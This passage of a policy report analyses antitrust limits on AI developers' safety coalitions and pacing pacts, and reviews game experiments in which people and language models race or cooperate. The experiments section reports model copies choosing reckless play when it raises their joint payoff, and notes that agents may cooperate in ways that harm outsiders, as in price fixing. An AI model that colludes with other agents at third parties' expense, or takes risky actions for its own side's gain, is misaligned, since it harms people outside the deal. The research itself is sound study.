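| Set common tests that decide who may release | A certificate that customers or cloud providers insist on | Members may write tests that rivals fail | Depends on who sets the tests and who can pass them |
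| Agree on pace | A joint pause, or a shared limit on training | Customers get better models later | High |

Lawyers writing for Mondaq, a legal commentary website, draw a similar line. They see little difficulty in companies exchanging information about threats, incidents and defensive techniques, but more in discussions of capabilities, release dates and training budgets, because companies compete on all of these. The two kinds of information can be hard to separate. For example, when members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another about capabilities that cause concern, they also reveal how far their rivals have got.

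### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and the agreement serves no wider joint project, a court does not ask whether it did harm or was well meant. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

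A pact on the pace of AI development could count as a limit on output. The American law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save a pact that a court classifies as a bare limit on output. Two precedents support that view. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price because, it argued, cheap work could endanger the public. The Court held that judges may consider how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition is good. In 1990 it ruled against defence lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defence of poor clients, but the Court still found the boycott illegal per se.

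The Court has been more willing to weigh a restriction's effects when rivals must cooperate to have a product at all. In 1984 it did so for a limit on televised college football games, since teams can't play one another without common rules, but it still struck down the limit. AI developers can build models without one another, so this argument is harder for them to use.

According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) calls coordinated pausing perhaps the most useful safety measure available, but says a court could readily treat it as a limit on output.

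Even a promise that one company makes alone can raise antitrust questions. OpenAI's charter says that if a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Felstead points out that a promise only to stop competing might be a company's own decision, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't cover. Helping requires the rival's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement.

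### Protection short of an exemption

Congress and the agencies have allowed some cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, rather than the usual three times that amount. Joint testing of models could qualify, but the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't protect a pact to limit the pace of development. Felstead suggests that Congress could protect limits that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, if the process is public, temporary and open to review.

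Threat sharing has firmer protection from antitrust law. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress exempted companies that exchange signs of cyberattacks or ways to defend against them. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, had said in 2014 that such exchanges were unlikely to raise concerns. But much information about dangerous AI behaviour is unrelated to cyberattacks, and Felstead recommends an express exemption for it.

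A company with a specific plan can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says how it would view the plan. Judges may find the letter persuasive, but it can't stop a state or a customer from suing.

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the two agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), which described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. The zones never covered agreements that were illegal per se, so they would not have protected a joint slowdown. They were more useful to companies planning joint tests or research.

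The agencies withdrew the guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration, arguing that they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner at the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026, under the Trump administration, the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the rewriting as under way in July, and the newsletter AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* noted that the comment period had closed in May without a replacement. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, proposed protecting research collaborations whose members hold up to 25% of a market, a limit that a coalition of the leading AI companies would almost certainly exceed.

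Felstead and Miller disagree about how much the gap matters. Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit deters companies even from cooperation that a court would approve. He suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic included only models already on the market when they tested each other's systems in 2025. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, in effect replies that developers have more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection.

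European law is no easier on a joint slowdown. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include limits on "technical development". An agreement can be exempt if it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A separate regulation protects much joint research, partly on the ground, quoted by Felstead, that companies with complementary skills achieve more together. Companies can also break EU law without signing anything. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports the European Commission's position that, for pricing software, coordinated conduct or an exchange of information is enough.

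### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination on pace were "legally challenging". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The limits he had in mind went beyond conversation and, according to Holland & Knight's summary, included caps on the computing power used in training, rules about training runs, and limits on using AI to improve AI.

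Ferguson reacted three days later, telling an audience in Washington, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits.

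Former officials from the other party were no more supportive. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wrote that existing laws could deal with dangerous products and that AI was not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same years, said that companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. He also thought genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption, because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

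Stanley Woodward, who was in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division in September, also thought existing law was sufficient. But he pointed to the 2014 statement on cyber threats as a model and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.

All four treat cooperation on safety as legal, but that doesn't settle whether an agreement on pace is legal or needed. Kanter and Khan see no need for an exemption because they think each company can make its own products safe. Amodei argues that a company would lose too much by doing so alone if its rivals carry on, and models of races between developers show how that could be true.

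For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as quick answers to requests for business review letters. One objected that judges would have to weigh lost competition against gains in safety, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. Another said industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors.

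The companies' requests grew broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Cohere's chief executive had already called the large American companies a cartel.

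An agency could not have granted everything the companies wanted, since the most it can promise is not to sue. The Sherman Act is a statute, and the lawyers on Mondaq stress that an agency can interpret an exemption but can't create one.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company also known as xAI, in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which lowered the value of the subscriptions. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want triple damages and a court order stopping the agreement.

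The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the proposal, and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the same day were the acceptance. They cite as confirmation a statement on 15 September by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) also reports a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked governments to support a global effort.

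The plaintiffs also cite the waiver request as evidence. They argue that Amodei would not have asked for a waiver unless he understood that the plan was coordination between rivals, and that Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption shows intent. If judges accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask the government for permission in public, though regulators should want them to ask.

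The suit accepts that AI may be dangerous. The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. That objection is close to the rule from the engineers' case. The plaintiffs don't object to a company that slows down by its own choice or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies that ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

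The plaintiffs' weakest point is showing that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need facts that suggest one, and that similar behavior by companies is not enough. Musk and Hassabis backed a direction, but nobody named a speed, a date or a penalty. Lehane's remark is the best evidence of joint work, but OpenAI confirmed the same day that it was planning a standards body with Google and Anthropic, so he may have meant tests rather than pace.

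The plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed. Anthropic released a new model four days after they sued, and Google announced one eight days after that. Damages are hard to prove when no slowdown is visible in the companies' releases, though the plaintiffs could argue that the releases would otherwise have come sooner or been better.

No reported ruling has yet dealt with these questions. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

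Four nonprofit groups sued on 12 November for the opposite reason. *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, in Tom's Guide, reports that they want a California state court to bar the same four companies and Meta from developing or releasing new models. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. If the groups won, the companies would have to stop because of a court order rather than an agreement.

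Meta is a defendant in the nonprofits' case but not in the subscribers' one, because Zuckerberg had not endorsed a general slowdown and the company stayed out of the coalition. Legal risk of this kind makes joining a coalition less attractive. In the example of six identical developers, a member of a pact of three gets the same payoff whether it stays or leaves, so any legal cost makes it leave. A pact of two survives a legal cost of up to 0.5 per member. Keeping all six in a pact would take a reward or penalty of at least the 7.5 already needed plus the legal cost.

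### A pace that suits the members

A court that weighs a pact's effects needs to know whether the public gains from it. The companies' agreement is poor evidence of this because, like a cartel, they would choose the development speed that maximizes their joint profit. They would leave out customers' losses from waiting for better models, which favor a faster speed, and the harm a disaster would do to people who are not customers, which favors a slower one.

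Suppose that delaying new models costs the companies $1 billion a month in profit and costs their customers $3 billion a month in benefits. At first, delay reduces the chance of a disaster by one percentage point a month, and this rate falls evenly to zero after 12 months. A disaster would destroy $300 billion of the companies' own value. Acting together, they will wait until another month reduces their expected loss by only $1 billion, which happens after eight months. The best delay for the public depends on how much a disaster would cost everybody else:

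| Loss to everybody else in a disaster | Delay the companies choose together | Best delay for the public |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 8 months | 4 months |
| $900 billion | 8 months | 8 months |
| $2,700 billion | 8 months | 10.4 months |

With these invented numbers, the companies in the top row agree to a delay so much longer than the best one that the public does no better than with no delay. In the bottom row, the public would want a longer delay than the companies agree on.

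Judges would have trouble telling these cases apart. They can count the customers' wait as a loss of competition, and they could count safety as a quality that customers want in a product. But a disaster's harm to people who never bought the product is not an effect on competition, and after the engineers' case a judge may have to ignore it. A court could then strike down a pact from the middle or bottom row. Congress can take everybody's losses into account, which is a good reason for Congress to decide the pace, rather than the courts or the companies.

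Companies may also want to slow down simply to save money. Much of what they spend on a race only offsets what their rivals spend. If a joint delay saved them $2 billion a month in such spending, they would gain by waiting even if their models were harmless. Competitors' willingness to pause together is therefore weak evidence of risk.

Shared ownership strengthens the motive to hold back. AI Central reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, while Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic. If Microsoft took $100 of profit from OpenAI, it would bear about $27 of the loss, so it gains less by competing hard. The stake makes Microsoft more willing to hold back, whether for safety or for profit.

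### Tests that keep rivals out

A shared test can harm competition without slowing any of the companies that wrote it. Suppose a certificate costs $20 million per model. That is $2 per customer for a company with ten million paying customers, but $200 per customer for a newcomer with 100,000. Because the cost is fixed, it puts smaller companies at a disadvantage even if the members haven't rigged the test.

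Members of a safety coalition can choose what its safety test measures. If they require evidence that only a very large safety team can produce, or set the passing score just below what their own models achieve, a rival may fail even though its model is no more dangerous than theirs. A member that has a say over the test also affects when a competitor's model can go on sale.

The US Supreme Court has considered claims that competitors abused a safety test and a vote on a safety code. In the 1950s the American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave approved ones a seal, and gas companies refused to supply gas to burners without it. A manufacturer whose burner had failed sued, saying that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Court ruled in 1961 that this was a valid claim under the Sherman Act. In the second case, makers of steel pipes for electrical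 wiring filled a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its model safety code. The Court held in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable.

The gas case is the more relevant warning for AI. A seal of approval does little harm while customers can ignore it, but much more once suppliers of something essential require it. Google, one of the planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, also sells cloud computing. If cloud providers agreed to serve only certified developers, the Authority would gain the power to punish that it now lacks, and an uncertified developer could be shut out of the market.

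Existing tests don't yet work this way, since each lab's thresholds bind only itself and the government institutes can't block a release.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing shows how access to an AI model can become a benefit of coalition membership. Anthropic formed the consortium so that members could use its Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members share technical information and good practice, and only they can use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as far more capable than any model sold to the public.

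Anthropic has a serious safety reason for the restriction. A model that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers, so giving it only to a few trusted defenders lets them repair their systems before others can exploit the flaws.

But companies outside the project may compete with those inside it. A security firm with access can find problems that a rival without it can't, and may win the rival's customers. AI Central reports that an April article in ProMarket, an academic publication on competition, argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1. The article also noted that AI companies had previously overstated security risks to justify limiting access to their models.

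A court would probably ask who agreed with whom. A company may generally choose its own customers, and Anthropic could have withheld Mythos from everyone. The case against Glasswing would be stronger if its members had a say over which of their competitors could join, or if they had agreed to keep the model from competitors.

Project Glasswing also creates both positive and negative externalities. When a member repairs widely used software, everyone who runs it is safer, including outsiders. But an outsider loses out if a member wins business because it had the model first. The net effect on a particular outsider depends on whether it mainly uses software or sells security.

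### Do the safeguards weaken the coalition?

Lawyers and officials have proposed ways to keep a safety coalition from becoming a cartel. These safeguards also affect whether members stay, because exclusive benefits, penalties for outsiders and knowledge of rivals' plans can hold a coalition together but can also help a cartel.

The lawyers on Mondaq advise companies to define their cooperation narrowly, exchange as little sensitive information as possible and leave each member to make its own decisions. This reduces the legal risk of sharing information about threats, with little loss to the coalition. But a pact on the pace of development depends on firms seeing each other's progress, which the lawyers want them to keep private. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can see the other's progress and respond to it.

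An outside evaluator could reduce the conflict by collecting the sensitive information and telling the other members only whether a company has crossed an agreed limit. It would have to be strict about sharing nothing more. Mayer Brown reports that two federal appeals courts judged pricing software by whether it pooled competitors' private data. An evaluator that passed details between the labs it worked in could face a similar question.

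A conditional promise also carries legal risk. A company that offers to slow down if named rivals do the same is making a proposal, and a rival that makes the matching promise may be accepting it. The subscribers say this happened on 12 September.

A pact to limit the pace of AI development loses nothing by admitting any company that accepts its rules, because its members want more companies to hold back. A pact of this kind that turned companies away would deserve suspicion. Open membership does make a club that pools something valuable less profitable, but it doesn't end the club. In Yi's example of four firms, three of them earn most by keeping the fourth out, but all four together still earn more than they would separately.

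A coalition can let anybody join on equal terms but share its testing tools only with members, which preserves a reason to join. This approach suits Glasswing poorly because a consortium that handles a dangerous model has to refuse some applicants. Published admission criteria and a right to appeal to somebody other than a competitor would help more there.

If nobody on the panel that sets the safety tests sells models, a developer has less reason to fear that a competitor has written a test for it to fail. This could bring in companies such as Cohere, whose objection is to who writes the rules. But large companies may have joined partly to write those rules, so an independent panel also takes away a benefit of membership. They can still put pressure on a test-setter that depends on their fees. A member that fails a fair test also has a reason to leave, a problem FINRA avoids because its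 membership is compulsory.

A government official who attends the companies' safety talks can stop them from turning to prices or customers. But attendance doesn't protect the companies from private lawsuits, and the subscribers in *Buist* stress that no agency compelled the companies' conduct. A government order limiting the pace of development protects the companies more, because they are then obeying a law rather than making their own agreement. The government can also punish a company that breaks the limit, which makes the limit more stable than a private pact.

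The weakness is that the coalition then depends on the government's willingness to act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Having an American official as chair would also do little to reassure Chinese developers. China Daily, a state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

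## Do people and language models keep to cooperative groups in experiments?

Coalition theory assumes that players calculate what each choice is worth to them. Researchers have tested how people and language models choose, usually in small games played for points. None of the players had signed a safety pact, so the experiments test only parts of one: whether players hold back when a rival does, whether they stay in a group, and what keeps them there. Because people run AI developers, experiments with people are a better guide to developers' behavior than experiments with models, which are more useful for predicting how AI agents will behave.

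### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points per round, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. Each race had a 20% chance of ending after every round from the fifth on, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split them.

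Only a winner, or a company that tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. If each player makes the same choice in every round, the average payoffs are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
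|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so they have no reason to want a pact. At 60% and 90%, the table shows a trust dilemma, because Safe is the best choice only against a Safe rival. But players can change their choices between rounds, so a rival can beat a player who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds. The rival then wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it even at the highest setting.

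Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

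The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player half a step behind had about 16% higher odds of choosing Unsafe than a player who was level. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

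The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. They also recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but the experiment can't show how people would behave with less competition, because every participant had a rival and the same incentive to win.

### Which member defects first?

The players started level and stayed level while both chose Safe, so a player could fall behind only after the rival had chosen Unsafe more often. Falling behind may explain why a second player abandons caution, but not why the first one does. The best clue to the first defection is that some players chose Unsafe in the opening round, before they had anything to respond to.

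In a real safety coalition, some developers would already be ahead of others. If the falling-behind effect is real, the laggard is the member most likely to defect, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a leader pauses and the laggard races. Testing this would require an experiment that gives one player a head start.

The response to a rival's last move matters more for a pact. If one developer breaks the agreed pace and another matches it, a single breach can end restraint for everybody. Some of this matching may be deliberate punishment, which keeps firms in line in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and some may be fear of losing. The two look the same in the data, but a player who is punishing a breach will return to Safe once the rival does, while a frightened player may want to get ahead first.

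The main reason for a safety coalition is that one developer's recklessness endangers the others, but the experiment leaves this out. An Unsafe choice could cause a setback only for the player who made it, and the rival suffered only by losing the race. The players also could not talk, sign anything or check what the other planned, so their behaviour shows how people race without a pact rather than how well they would keep one.

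### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They compared the first five rounds with those of the human players and estimated which facts best predicted a player's next choice:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
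| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance from the rival |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but it responded to its rival differently. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people do, but was far more cautious. The entry for GPT-5-nano means little, because the model chose Unsafe so rarely that the method could not predict those choices better than chance.

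People also varied much more than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. A coalition of agents that all run on the same model may therefore be more predictable than a coalition of companies, but its members would share any weakness the model has.

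Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every round at the 10% setting and almost never at 90%. At each setting, that choice gives two identical players the highest payoff in the table. In this game, two copies that act in their joint interest will both be reckless whenever that gives them both a higher payoff. A designer can't rely on cooperation between agents to make them safe, because the people an accident would hurt are not players.

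The models' instructions affected their choices more than their position in the race did. Some prompts included a sentence describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to their choices. Whoever writes an agent's instructions can therefore largely decide whether it acts cautiously, which is control that no member of a safety coalition has over a rival company.

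With three to five players, the researchers tested only the two small OpenAI models:

| Players | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

These numbers do not show whether larger groups are more careful, partly because the payoffs change with group size. If everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 0.33 points a round in a group of three but loses 0.20 in a group of five, and a tied prize is split more ways. GPT-5-nano did show the falling-behind pattern when its prompt did not describe the executive, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described a daring executive, the pattern reversed. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because a company that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so ends up in the lead.

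### Did the models understand the race?

Before interpreting the models' choices, Pham and colleagues asked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, 685 questions to test whether it could follow the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always looked up the payoff for a single round correctly. But it worked out the current state of a race from its history only 37% of the time, updated the state correctly after a move 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff correctly 17% of the time. A model like this can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without correctly tracking who is winning.

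This check did not cover the seven models in the comparison. Larger and newer models may understand the race much better, but nobody can tell from their moves alone.

The wording of the game also changed the results. When the researchers told the same race as eight different stories, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The story affected the model's choices when P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. Showing the model the correct arithmetic for the current round raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

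Pham and colleagues describe all their findings as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they tested. The same caution applies to other experiments in which language models play games, since a model that cooperates under one description of a problem may not cooperate under another.

### A stable grouping need not be a cooperative one

A grouping is stable if nobody wants to move. It is cooperative if members do something together that costs each of them something and leaves them all better off. The study by Guo and colleagues shows how easily the two come apart. It gives a group S of k agents the value

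v(S) = average over skills of the group's best score − 0.15 × k^1.3

The members split this value equally. The last term is the cost of coordinating, which is 0.15 for one agent, 0.37 for two and 0.63 for three. The formula gives these values for every group in the earlier example of three agents with different strengths:

| Group | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Value | Each member gets |
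|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Every agent does best alone, so the stable outcome is no cooperation at all.

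Under this formula, any group of agents is worth less than its members are worth separately, because its best score on a skill can't exceed the sum of its members' scores, and the coordination cost grows faster than the number of members. If the members split the group's value equally, at least one of them would gain by leaving, so the only grouping that can be stable is every agent on its own.

Sometimes no grouping is stable. Guo and colleagues describe a strong agent that gets 0.85 alone and a weak one that gets 0.25 alone. Together, each would get 0.32, so the weak agent gains by joining the strong one and the strong agent gains by leaving. Once the strong agent leaves, the weak one again gains by joining it.

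### What 73% stability measures

Guo and colleagues also let six agents running on real models form groups, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents answered questions that needed mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round they said whether they would rather stay in their group or move, and one of them could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. They ran 400 episodes for each of six ways of forming groups, 2,400 in all.

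| How the agents decided | Share of episodes that ended in a stable grouping | Consistency of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Asked directly | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Asked to reason step by step | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Asked to compare skills, costs and each member's share | 73.2% | 0.86 |

Of the other two methods, a simple rule that moved each agent to the most valuable group reached 52.1%, and a vote among several answers from the same model reached 62.7%.

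The formula gives each of the six agents between 0.51 and 0.57 for working alone, and gives each member of the best possible pair 0.19. Agents following the formula would all have worked alone, but the groups had about two members on average. The researchers judged whether a grouping was stable by asking each agent three times whether it would prefer another group and taking the majority answer. The 73.2% is therefore the share of episodes in which the agents said they were content with their groups.

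In one of the study's examples, a GPT-4 agent working alone joined two others, reasoning that its mathematics would complement their knowledge of facts. The grouping then settled, and the researchers counted it as stable, although the agent's share under the formula had fallen from 0.57 to 0.04.

The formula may be wrong rather than the agent's choice. In the same experiment, mixed teams that compared skills and costs scored 0.81 for accuracy in answering questions, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for teams built on one model and 0.72 for agents that the researchers asked directly. Working together may have been worthwhile for reasons that the formula's coordination cost hides. If so, the agents cooperated sensibly, but the theory does not explain why.

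The study's first theorem doesn't cover these agents either. It guarantees that a stable grouping exists and that agents can find it quickly, under several conditions. One is that agents reliably recognise the better of two groups unless the groups' values are very close. The smallest difference between values in this experiment was about 0.08, so the theorem requires an error below 0.04. The measured errors were 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, roughly 3.5 to 5.5 times the limit.

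Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a second theorem, which gives a minimum probability of stability based on how consistently agents answer the same question. The minimum is 35%, well below the observed 73.2%. But one input, the chance that consistent agents settle down, comes from the experiment itself. With the theoretical value instead, the minimum is about 14%, which random groups also exceed.

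Consistency does seem to matter, since the methods that made agents answer more consistently also produced more stable groupings. But an agent that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent, so a designer can expect these groups to hold without knowing whether they are the right ones.

The model also leaves out externalities between coalitions, so the free riding that threatens a safety coalition can't arise. The results are weak evidence about whether agents would stay in such a coalition, even if language models newer than the 2024 ones tested turn out to be more consistent.

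### Which arrangements get models to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in games where one player can exploit another. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The study also used two other two-player games and a game in which three players pay into a common pool. The models played in every possible combination, making more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

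Before the rules were changed, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. The researchers then kept the same models but changed the rules. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened. With reputation, players meet new partners and see their past behaviour. With a mediator, players can delegate their decision to a program whose plan everyone knows, such as one that cooperates only if all players delegate. With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each does.

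In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract that makes a lone defector give 1.5 to its partner is enough to make cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 from mutual defection.

Tewolde and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 means that everybody defects and 1 that everybody cooperates. They also simulated what would happen if users switched to whichever models earned the most:

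| Arrangement | Score with equal numbers of each model | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

They prove that all of these arrangements except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation among players who look several moves ahead, and that the simpler form can do so under a slightly weaker test. Universal defection also remains stable under each arrangement, so the theory can't predict how they rank. Tewolde, summarizing the work in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators do better because they make the changed incentives easy to see. A model that reads a partner's record must first work out what that record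 implies. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which suggests that the models struggled with this.

Some models earned much more than others under contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, because contracts also move points between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes too nice, earned only 0.56. A member that earns so little from a contract might not sign the next one.

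The best arrangements need someone to enforce them. In these experiments, the game software carried out every payment and every mediator's plan. The company that runs a platform for AI agents could do the same, so binding agreements are more practical among agents than among rival developers, who have no such enforcer for a pact on the pace of development. Repetition, the arrangement closest to the developers' situation, reached 0.59 with a mixed population, and players in those games could see one another's moves from the previous three rounds.

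A high score here means only that the players did well. Tewolde points out that agents may cooperate in ways that harm other people, as they do when they fix prices, and that tests need to check who is harmed.

### Similarity as a basis for groups

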